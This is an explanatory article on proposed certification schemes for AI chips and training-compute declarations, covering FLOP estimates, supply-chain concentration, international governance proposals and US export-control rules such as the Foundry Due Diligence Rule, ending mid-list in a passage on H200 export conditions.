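# Certification schemes for AI accelerators and training-compute declarations

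## What is certified, what is declared, and why chips are the starting point

In a certification scheme for AI accelerators, a named issuer vouches for the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence, or for whoever holds them. The issuer might be a manufacturer, an auditor, a government or an international agency. It might certify a chip's identity, its owner, its location or the country whose rules apply to it. A training-compute declaration is a developer's or a state's own report of how much computation went into training an AI model. Some proposals would combine the two so that governments could know where the large stocks of AI chips are and what their owners do with them. No international scheme of this kind exists, but its designers could build on national rules, chiefly export controls on chips and reporting duties for large models.

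### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to carry out many simple calculations at the same time. An ordinary computer's central processor handles varied work, but AI models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and accelerators have circuits specialised for that operation. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), is the usual reference point. Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor supply it with numbers fast enough to keep it busy.

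A training run produces a new model. The model is essentially a very long list of numbers, which chips adjust little by little as they process huge amounts of data, until the model's outputs improve. For a leading model, thousands of closely connected chips work as one machine for weeks or months. The same kind of chip can also run the finished model for users, so finding accelerators in a building does not show whether anyone is training a model there.

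Training compute is measured in FLOP, and is the total number of arithmetic operations a training run performs on numbers with a fractional part. People often confuse it with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the compute spent on a task to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

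Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a round figure of the right order for an H100 at work. Together they complete 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a run of 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The same chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their speed and the number of days can therefore calculate the most compute the owner could have used. Showing how much the owner actually used, and on what, requires other evidence.

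### Five acts, one data centre

The same 10,000 chips can go through five procedures that policy papers often treat as one. Before the chips leave the country of sale, the seller may need a government's permission to ship them. Licensing means that an authority allows in advance something that would otherwise be unlawful. When the chips arrive, someone enters each serial number in a chip registry, along with the owner and the address, and updates the entry whenever a chip changes owner. This kind of registration creates a record without assessing anyone.

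The company then writes to its regulator that it owns 10,000 H100s and spent 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a new model between March and May. This is a declaration, and the regulator has only the company's word for it. Next, an auditor visits, compares the racks with the registry and signs a statement that the site meets the scheme's standard. The signed statement is certification, and its worth depends heavily on who signs. If the company or its own government signs, this is self-certification.

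Verification means that someone other than the declarer checks whether a declaration is correct and complete. Correctness is easier to check, by counting racks, reading serial numbers and comparing the dates with the electricity bills. Completeness is harder because the evidence of an omission is outside the declared site. If the company keeps another 3,000 chips in a warehouse abroad, every statement it has made about the data centre is still true. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as the ability to detect non-compliance, and assumes an opponent who is actively hiding something. It also calls for detection before a cheating state has gained a meaningful lead.

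Each of these acts can happen without the others. A government can license an export and never check the goods afterwards, and a registry can be accurate without anyone auditing it. The acts can also be combined with little effort. An essay on compute governance in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, proposes that anyone with many chips "preregister" each training run, meaning that they declare it in advance. The developer and the data-centre operator, usually separate companies, could both file a declaration, and a regulator could then compare the two without sending an inspector.

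### Why proposals start from hardware

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and chips. Data and algorithms can be copied across a border as files, but a chip can only be in one place at a time. The Asterisk essay quotes OpenAI researchers who observed in 2020 that a chip performs a finite, known number of operations per second and consists of materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". Manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, and registries already exist for cars, shares and fissile material. The essay prices Nvidia's A100 and H100 at $10,000 to $40,000 each, so the imagined data centre holds between $100 million and $400 million of chips, and purchases of that size tend to leave paperwork.

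Pistillo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. A regulator can express training compute as a number, a developer can estimate it before a run starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards. Because a very large run costs millions of dollars, a rule tied to compute also exempts nearly all university groups and small firms.

Another reason to start with chips is that few companies supply them. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip shipments, credits Nvidia with about 65.5% of the computing capacity that the listed designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. That was 2.96 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any mix of hardware as the number of H100s with the same performance. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD, Amazon and Huawei with between 130,000 and 230,000 each. Higher figures for Nvidia's share usually describe a narrower market. Gizmodo,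 for instance, gives Nvidia's rivals only 10% of AI GPUs, a category that excludes Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. On Voronoi's figures, a scheme whose rules covered only GPUs would miss more than 25% of the capacity shipped that quarter.

Most of these companies design chips and pay a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. TSMC of Taiwan held 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026), with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% for the second quarter, within a point of Counterpoint's figure for that quarter. Both counts cover all kinds of chips. For the most advanced logic chips alone, the If Anyone Builds It campaign puts TSMC's share at around 90% in its notes to a draft treaty.

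TSMC in turn depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies them, as RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026) noted in April. High-bandwidth memory comes from three firms. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026, which total 101% because of rounding.

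EUV machines are the narrowest point in this chain, but they may not be the best place to count chips. Knowing where every machine is would show who can make advanced chips, but not how many they made or who bought them. The If Anyone Builds It campaigners would start monitoring at memory production and logic chip fabrication, follow the chips through packaging, testing and assembly into servers, and also watch the EUV machines. They expect little disruption to other industries. Phone processors may come off the same production line, but an inspector could recognise a current AI chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its matrix-multiplying circuits.

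AI chips can be counted, but no one has published a count. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates most sales because the companies do not disclose them. AMD reports its AI chips and server processors as one revenue line, so the researchers guess the split and divide by a guessed price. For Huawei's 2025 output, they found outside estimates ranging from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the analysis firm SemiAnalysis). Part of that gap may come from definitions, since the Commerce figure possibly covers only chips from an all-Chinese supply chain. Even so, the fourfold range gives a fair idea of how much information a registry would add.

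Rapid growth in computing capacity makes it practical to start with new chips. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, reports that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If that pace continued and all manufacturers took part, a registry of only new chips would cover about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity after one year.

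That proviso is the weak point, because the supply chain may become less concentrated. You et al. note that Huawei relied on TSMC for logic chips and on imported high-bandwidth memory until the United States tightened its controls. Those controls give Huawei a strong reason to find domestic replacements, and a scheme that depended on the cooperation of TSMC and the Korean memory makers would not cover a fully Chinese supply chain.

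Hardware other than accelerators can also do the arithmetic. The Asterisk essay works through a deliberately extreme case, training GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model of 2020) on laptops. This would take around 10,000 MacBook Pros running for a month. The laptops would cost $24 million to buy, while the cost of training GPT-3 the ordinary way had fallen below $1 million. The essay judged the laptop version infeasible at the time of writing, mainly because distant machines exchange data too slowly. A business would never accept such a penalty, but a state with no other way to get the computing power might accept a smaller one.

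Finally, compute is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms can achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and some harmful models need little compute. Pistillo and colleagues therefore treat a compute threshold as a filter for selecting models to examine more closely, with a procedure for updating the threshold. Similarly, a chip certificate can establish who has the means to train a large model, but not that the model is safe.

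### What a scheme might be for

The quality of evidence needed depends on what the evidence is for. Three purposes recur in the literature, and a scheme built for one may be useless for another.

A government that wants to enforce export controls needs to know whether chips have reached a forbidden buyer or country. For the imagined data centre, it needs to know whether the 10,000 chips are still in the building and still belong to the named owner. What they compute is mostly irrelevant. The evidence can be incomplete, because an exporting government can refuse the next licence or open an investigation on suspicion, and spot checks deter some smuggling even if they miss a good deal. Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, the US State Department's programme for commercial arms exports, as an existing model. Its officials check on transactions before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

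Triggering safety duties requires evidence of use. The law requires developers to test or report on any model whose training compute exceeds a threshold, so the regulator needs the total of 3 × 10²⁵ and has little need for serial numbers. The developer's own calculation is usually enough. If the true total were 4 × 10²⁵, the error would matter only if a legal threshold lay between the two values. The regulator also has jurisdiction over the company, so it can demand records and punish false statements. If the rule wrongly covers a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary testing.

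An international limit on training is far more demanding, because the suspected cheat may be a government that can use its own customs service, courts and police to hide the violation. Each state would hold back only while it believed the others were doing the same, and Wasil and colleagues argue that states are much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. The central problem is then making the registry of chips complete. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. A registry that captured 99.9% of it would miss 20,000, enough to fill the imagined data centre twice. Half of those, running for 90 days, could exceed the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP that Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. Whether a gap of that size is tolerable depends on where the states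 set the limit.

The tools for this purpose are also the least mature. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods, from satellite images to location tracking on the chip, and concede that none is foolproof and that several hardware-based ones need more research. To tell whether an unauthorised run had taken place, even an inspector inside a declared data centre would probably need the chips there to have logged their activity.

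Existing law is likewise more established for chips than for training compute. Export controls on AI chips are in force and have been costly for chipmakers. AMD took an $800 million charge when the United States restricted its MI308 in April 2025, even though the company had adapted that chip for China to satisfy earlier rules. Compute thresholds have a mixed record. The European Union included one in its AI Act in 2024, but the 2023 US executive order lasted less than fifteen months, and California's governor vetoed a state bill that contained another. An international limit on training has only been proposed.

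## Choosing what to certify: a chip, a data centre, a company or a country

A government that wanted assurance about the imagined data centre and its 10,000 H100s could ask for a certificate for the type of chip, the data centre itself, the company that owns it or the country it is in. Proposals exist for all four, and they differ in who issues the certificate, the standard applied and the consequences of not having one. They also overlap, since several would make one kind of approval a condition for another.

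### A country

In the broadest proposals, each country inspects its own companies and an international body judges how well the country does so. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". It would cover only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

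IAIO auditors would check whether a country has written the international standards into law and whether its authorities can reliably enforce them. For the second check, Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering. FATF reads countries' laws and also assesses countries against eleven practical outcomes.

States would still have to agree on the standards, but the proposal sketches a version with three licences. A developer would need one for any model that takes more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would need a second to operate as a firm, which it would get by showing that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules so far. A data centre with more than about 1,000 suitable chips would need the third. Its operator would have to account for every chip bought from a manufacturer, report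 customers who train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and turn away unlicensed firms. National regulators would issue all three licences, so the owner of the imagined data centre would not normally deal with the IAIO. Small states could ask the organisation to monitor firms on their behalf, but would still have to impose any penalties themselves.

Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop sending it chips. This approach is modelled on civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. Officials can stop an aircraft when it lands, but a foreign AI model may have helped to design a product without leaving any trace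 in it. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would have to develop further. A ban on chip exports looks much easier to enforce.

In support, they cite results from the older regimes. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure is strong evidence that the regimes worked, because aircraft and navigation also improved enormously over those 75 years, and a country can comply with FATF's recommendations without reducing money laundering. At most, the figures are evidence that governments will let an international body grade their regulators when access to markets depends on the grade.

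*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and judge whether each state meets them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear facilities. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states that fall short of the IAEA's safeguards.

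Belfield would build up to that refusal in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique ID, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. A paper trail shows who is responsible for each chip, so that the last recorded holder answers for one that disappears. Auditors visit a random selection of suppliers and data centres.
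3. Members require new chips to have security features. These might confirm a chip's location, limit how many chips can work together or disable a chip whose approval has lapsed.
4. Members withhold the chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The order makes sense, because an exporter that cannot trace its chips can do little to keep them from anyone. Belfield expects the refusal to hurt because advanced chips go out of date within years or even months, which makes them hard to stockpile. But the loss would be gradual. If the imagined data centre's country lost its certificate tomorrow, the data centre's owner would still have the 10,000 H100s and could complete another run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP every 90 days.

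Belfield also sets out the drawbacks. Refusing chips to some states would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, although existing export controls already do that. Like the NPT, the agreement would divide states into those that may have a powerful technology and those that may not, and large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent this. China is the hardest case, and Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without it is more likely. He argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips that export controls now deny it. Until China joined, the certificate would provide no information about the country most able to build its own supply chain.

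### A data centre or a cluster

Both country schemes rely on governments to police companies in their own territory and report the results honestly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so it would send inspectors into the buildings. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until it can be done safely. Their draft agreement would do this mainly by limiting training and restricting research.

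The draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips whose combined computing capacity or memory is "greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a task together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would not count as a covered cluster, but adding a third in the same building would make them one. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a covered cluster.

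Each government would have 120 days to bring its covered clusters into declared facilities. It would also send a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues call the facilities declared and monitored rather than certified, but the effect is similar, because the chips may run only while the agency can rule out prohibited uses.

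The main prohibited use is large-scale training. The draft bans training runs above a "Strict Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and requires further training of an existing model to stay below 10²³ FLOP. A developer who wants to exceed the "Monitored Threshold" of 10²² FLOP must first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are very low by current standards. The imagined data centre would pass the Monitored Threshold after about 42 minutes and the Strict Threshold in less than three days. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, which also shows how quickly the example figure in the 2023 IAIO proposal became dated.

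The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used fairly efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do a training run that requires approval without getting it, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

Article VI of the draft is meant to keep the register complete as factories make new chips. Monitors would follow each chip from the production line to its installation in a declared cluster. A factory that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's Executive Council could also cap annual production, so that no member could build up a large stock and then withdraw. Article VII requires continuous checks on how the chips are used. Possible methods include inspectors, cameras and power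 measurements. If those checks cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off. No other proposal has so severe a penalty for losing approval. In Belfield's scheme, for example, an uncertified country could go on using the chips it had.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and admit that the 16-chip limit would be hard to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be difficult to find. They also allow lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, and concede that other members might consider this unfair. This exception could matter a great deal in an agreement between two military rivals. Site approval also depends on a country's membership, since the draft sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

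### A type of chip

An exporting country can set conditions for chips on its own, whereas placing foreign inspectors in data centres would take a treaty. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga proposes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issue a "High Security" certificate for chips with built-in protection against smuggling or misuse. BIS would certify each chip model once, and the approval would cover every identical unit. The manufacturer would have to supply the evidence, for instance by paying independent evaluators to attack the chip, because BIS lacks the staff and money to do all the testing.

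Burga's draft rule describes two kinds of protection. One lets the exporter and BIS check regularly, perhaps monthly, that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The other makes the chip much less useful for purposes such as training models with military applications, for example by slowing the connections between chips. Tampering with either protection must be expensive, and must be difficult or leave visible signs. The draft joins the two protections with "and/or", so a manufacturer could qualify a chip with location checks alone, and the certificate would then not be evidence of what the chip computes.

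Manufacturers could still export uncertified chips, but a buyer in one of the less trusted countries on Burga's list could receive only 200 H100-equivalents a year without an export licence, compared with 1,700 if the chips were certified. Chips for China and Russia would not qualify, because Burga expects that a determined state could defeat the protections. The certificate's value depends on other US rules. Burga designed it around those of 2025, and if the US allowed unrestricted sales to the listed countries, manufacturers would have little reason to apply.

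Burga also describes smuggling as extensive and the controls as easy to circumvent, whereas Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion relatively small. If Burga is right, Belfield's early phases, which rely on registry entries and occasional audits, would need support from the hardware sooner than planned.

### A company

US export rules already include lists of approved firms. An official examines a buyer's ownership, business and security once, and sellers can then supply that buyer without a new licence for every order. Burga describes one version, the National Validated End User authorisation, which required applicants to be able to verify that their chips had not left the intended country. BIS named signal timing as one possible method. A firm removed from such a list would have to apply for individual licences again. Approval can also cover suppliers, such as the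 chip designers that the United States approves.

Belfield would use company approval more forcefully, allowing only developers who accepted government oversight to accumulate the chips for a frontier training run. These developers would first have to give notice of a run, and later also submit a risk assessment, improve security, report on data-centre use and share the results of safety tests. Under the IAIO proposal, licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. Without that rule, a company that failed the test could rent computing power from one that had passed.

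Company approval seems manageable for the largest developers, since Belfield says five to ten matter. Lists of chip buyers are harder to control, because companies are easy to create. According to Burga, a smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. An examiner therefore has to trace ownership, and the draft High Security rule applies to any buyer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in a listed country.

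An honest owner may also have dishonest customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines identity checks on buyers of computing power with a chip registry, hardware limits and licensing. The paper argues that this scheme is liable to fail if its technical, tracing or regulatory part is missing.

### Comparing the four

Certifying countries requires the fewest decisions. ICAO has just over 190 member states, and an AI organisation would have no more countries than that to assess. Certifying chips also takes few decisions if each one covers a whole chip model. The number of data centres to certify depends on the size threshold. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could fill at most 20,000 data centres of 1,000 each, but 1.25 million clusters of 16. The real numbers would be far lower, because most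 AI chips are in large facilities. Continuous inspection would still be a huge task, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the agency order governments to consolidate chips into fewer places.

Site inspection is also the most intrusive option. Inspectors would have supervised access to all the code and data for a monitored training run, but could not take any of it away. Burga expects a location check to reveal only that a chip is somewhere within an area tens to hundreds of miles across. IAIO auditors might never see a model. Trager and colleagues count this as a major advantage, because a rival government could not use the audits to learn a company's secrets. But the evidence would be weaker, because the auditors would learn about the imagined data centre mainly from the regulator they were assessing.

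Country certification therefore depends more on honest governments than the other options do. To reduce this dependence, Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track the location and ownership of AI chips itself, so its auditors could check a government's account against those records. Similarly, the United States runs its own assessments of foreign aviation regulators rather than relying on ICAO alone. Site inspection also reduces the dependence but does not remove it, because national authorities begin the search for undeclared buildings, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government might sabotage its own search.

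A chip certificate depends less on the importing government, because the exporter can check the chip directly. Everyone else then has to trust the exporting government and the manufacturer. That may be acceptable for American export controls, but China would be very unlikely to accept a BIS certificate as proof that the United States was keeping to a training limit. Company lists similarly require others to trust the listing government, which may also need a foreign authority's help to examine a firm's records.

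The damage from one false certificate depends on how much it covers. A false site certificate affects one building, though a building like the imagined one could break a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days. A false company certificate may cover facilities in several countries. A mistake about a chip model applies to every unit sold, and BIS could revoke the certificate but could not recall chips from abroad. Burga replies that even then the United States would be no worse off, because certified chips get the same allowance that already applied to all chips. But if governments used certificates to permit sales they would otherwise refuse, a flaw discovered too late would leave them worse off.

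A false country certificate could expose the most chips, although certification need not guarantee exports, and Trager and colleagues expect members to keep other grounds for refusal. It would probably also last longest, because withdrawing certification from a large economy would also hurt the members that trade with it, giving them a reason to overlook its failures.

The choice therefore depends on the scheme's purpose. Chip and company certificates suit an exporter that wants to reduce smuggling and can tolerate some leakage. Country certificates suit safety rules that governments broadly want to enforce anyway. If rivals agree to limit training, only site inspection gives direct evidence of what the chips are doing, and inspectors would still need chip tracking to show that the list of sites is complete.

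| | Country | Data centre or cluster | Chip model | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | International agency | International agency, with US and Chinese inspectors | BIS | National government |
| Standard | Adequate laws and enforcement | Declared chips, no prohibited training | Location checks or limits on use, plus tamper resistance | Acceptable ownership, security and conduct |
| Loss without it | AI trade or new advanced chips | Permission to run the chips | Larger licence-free exports | Easier access to chips, or any large stock |
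| Number of certificates | Under 200 | Thousands or more, depending on threshold | One per model | Five to ten developers, many more buyers |
| Intrusion | Low | High | Low for location checks | Moderate |
| Dependence on honest governments | High | Moderate | High for the exporter, low for the importer | Moderate to high |
| Reach of one false certificate | A whole country | One site | Every unit sold | All the company's sites |

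## Certifying a chip when it is made

To certify chips by type, a government needs a test of whether each type is controlled and a party it trusts to apply that test. Under US export law, BIS defines the controlled class with two formulas, and since January 2025 it has specified whose statement it accepts when a factory is about to ship a new chip. The statement works like a certificate, though BIS does not call it one. Once a named party states that a chip is below a limit, the factory can ship it without the licence that a controlled chip might need.

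### Two formulas

The class is entry 3A090 on the US list of controlled goods. BIS set out the entry in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction it issued that February. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in multiplying large grids of numbers. Manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations, so the speed on the datasheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the length, in bits, of the numbers that the chip multiplies. The score of a chip with several processing units is the sum of their scores.

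Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed is about 1,979 trillion, which gives nearly the same TPP, because the chip can process about twice as many numbers when each is half as long. A manufacturer therefore gains little by choosing which speed to advertise. Where the results differ, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the doubled speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" grids, where the chip can skip some of the zeros.

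The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the raised kind used in advanced chips. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. BIS sorts chips into two classes:

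| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

These limits seem to be unchanged. National Law Review (2026) covers the amendments BIS made in November 2026 and mentions no new figures. Chips in either class can be exported, but the seller needs a licence for certain destinations, including China.

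The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the chip is in 3A090.a whatever its density. The density test matters for smaller chips. If a designer cut the H100 into quarters, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under the limit, but a buyer could order four times as many. Each quarter's density would still be 19.4, so it would stay in 3A090.a. To get below 5.92, the designer would have to spread the same performance over more than three times as much silicon, and the chip would still be in 3A090.b. BIS revised its limits in October 2023 after learning that chips the original limits didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those already restricted.

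Classification also depends on how a chip is marketed. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt from both classes if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, so the same silicon could be controlled in one product and exempt in another.

### Why the customer's word was not enough

A foundry works from its customer's design file and, until 2025, relied heavily on the customer's own statement of what the chip could do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) is the original version of what is usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It explains that a chip's performance is hard to work out from a design file, and that the customer's contract may forbid the foundry to try.

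In 2023 BIS gave foundries a rule of thumb that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence. But BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order dies just under the threshold, then hire a packaging company to combine several of them with memory into a more powerful finished chip.

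The danger became public in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, whose factories US rules had barred Huawei from using since 2020. According to press reports, TSMC traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the diversion as an example of how Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary designers to evade the controls. One of its two writers, a former TSMC lawyer, knows the foundry's side of the problem well.

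### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, step by step

The rule applies to any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes it is a data-centre chip in class 3A090.a. The exporter can rebut the presumption with an attestation from one of three sources. Without an attestation, it must treat the chip as controlled, even if the chip is for a router or a car.

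The most direct evidence is a datasheet from the designer showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits. BIS accepts this only from approved or authorized designers. A committee of US agencies considered companies' ownership, history of buying advanced chips and compliance with export law before BIS approved the first 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. A designer could be authorized without that vetting if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (such as China), and agreed to give the foundry information about itself.

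The foundry must pass that information to BIS every quarter, along with the names and quantities of the controlled chips it has made for the designer. It also completes a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination. These reports could help build a chip registry, but they leave out chips from approved designers, including Nvidia, which has the largest output.

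The foundry can make the attestation itself if it packages the chip outside Macau and the embargoed countries. It attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and does not have to measure performance. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The printed text gives no higher figure for 2028.

Packaging companies can make the same attestation if BIS has approved them. BIS initially approved 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

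The company estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. Suppose a start-up in Singapore orders a chip with two dies of 120 square millimetres each, made with a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre. Each die has at most 12 billion transistors and the package at most 24 billion, so TSMC could package the chip in Taiwan and attest that it is under the limit of 30 billion. The estimate may be well above the true number, but this doesn't matter if it is still under the limit. In a borderline case, the company can count more precisely by running standard software on the design file.

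BIS chose transistor counts because a foundry can check them, and it considered a chip below the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. But the margin looks thin. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a chip a quarter of its size would have about 20 billion, well under the limit, even though its TPP and performance density put it in class 3A090.a. The attestation would not change the chip's legal class, but it would remove the presumption meant to stop a dishonest customer. A transistor count works better for catching very large chips, including those assembled from several small dies.

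The rule also affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI. BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year and about 1,700 other submissions. CSIS points out that a foundry could fail to get approval to export a chip well below the performance limits only because no acceptable party would attest to it.

### Narrower exits from November 2026

BIS tightened the rule on 19 November 2026, in a package that also restricted remote access to AI chips. National Law Review reports that foundries and packagers can no longer rely on their own attestations if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of several country groups that include China, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The designer must then generally be approved or authorized. Because the location of the parent's headquarters also counts, a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in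 Europe.

TSMC's count of 24 billion transistors would no longer be enough for the start-up in Singapore. The start-up also could not become authorized, because Singapore is not one of the eligible partner countries. It would have to apply to BIS for approved status, or TSMC would have to treat its chip as controlled.

Chinese designers are in a worse position. They were never eligible for approved or authorized status, but under the 2025 rule they could have a smaller chip packaged by an approved company outside China, as CSIS advised them to do. The new rule appears to close this route, so a foundry would have to presume that every advanced chip a Chinese designer ordered was a controlled AI chip.

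BIS also introduced a licence requirement, for all destinations, on class 3A090.a chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns of immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel, who cannot be authorized and may not yet be approved.

Authorized status is temporary. It was due to become much harder to get after 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. After that date, a designer can be authorized only while its application for approval is pending, and for no more than 180 days. A company that applied on the last day would lose its authorized status at the end of June 2027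 unless BIS had approved it.

Overall, this replaces evidence about the chip with evidence about its designer. A foundry's transistor count is a crude measure, but it comes from the chip being exported, whereas an approved designer's datasheet is only as reliable as the vetting of that designer.

### Independent testing for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It has been in force since 15 January 2026 and gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but much faster memory, which the TPP formula does not measure.

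BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such exports to China. It now considers each application on its merits, provided that the chip was already on sale in the United States and the exporter supplies a set of certifications. Among other things, the exporter must certify or show that:

- sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take foundry capacity away from them;
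- the total TPP of that chip model sent to China and Macau is at most half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States;
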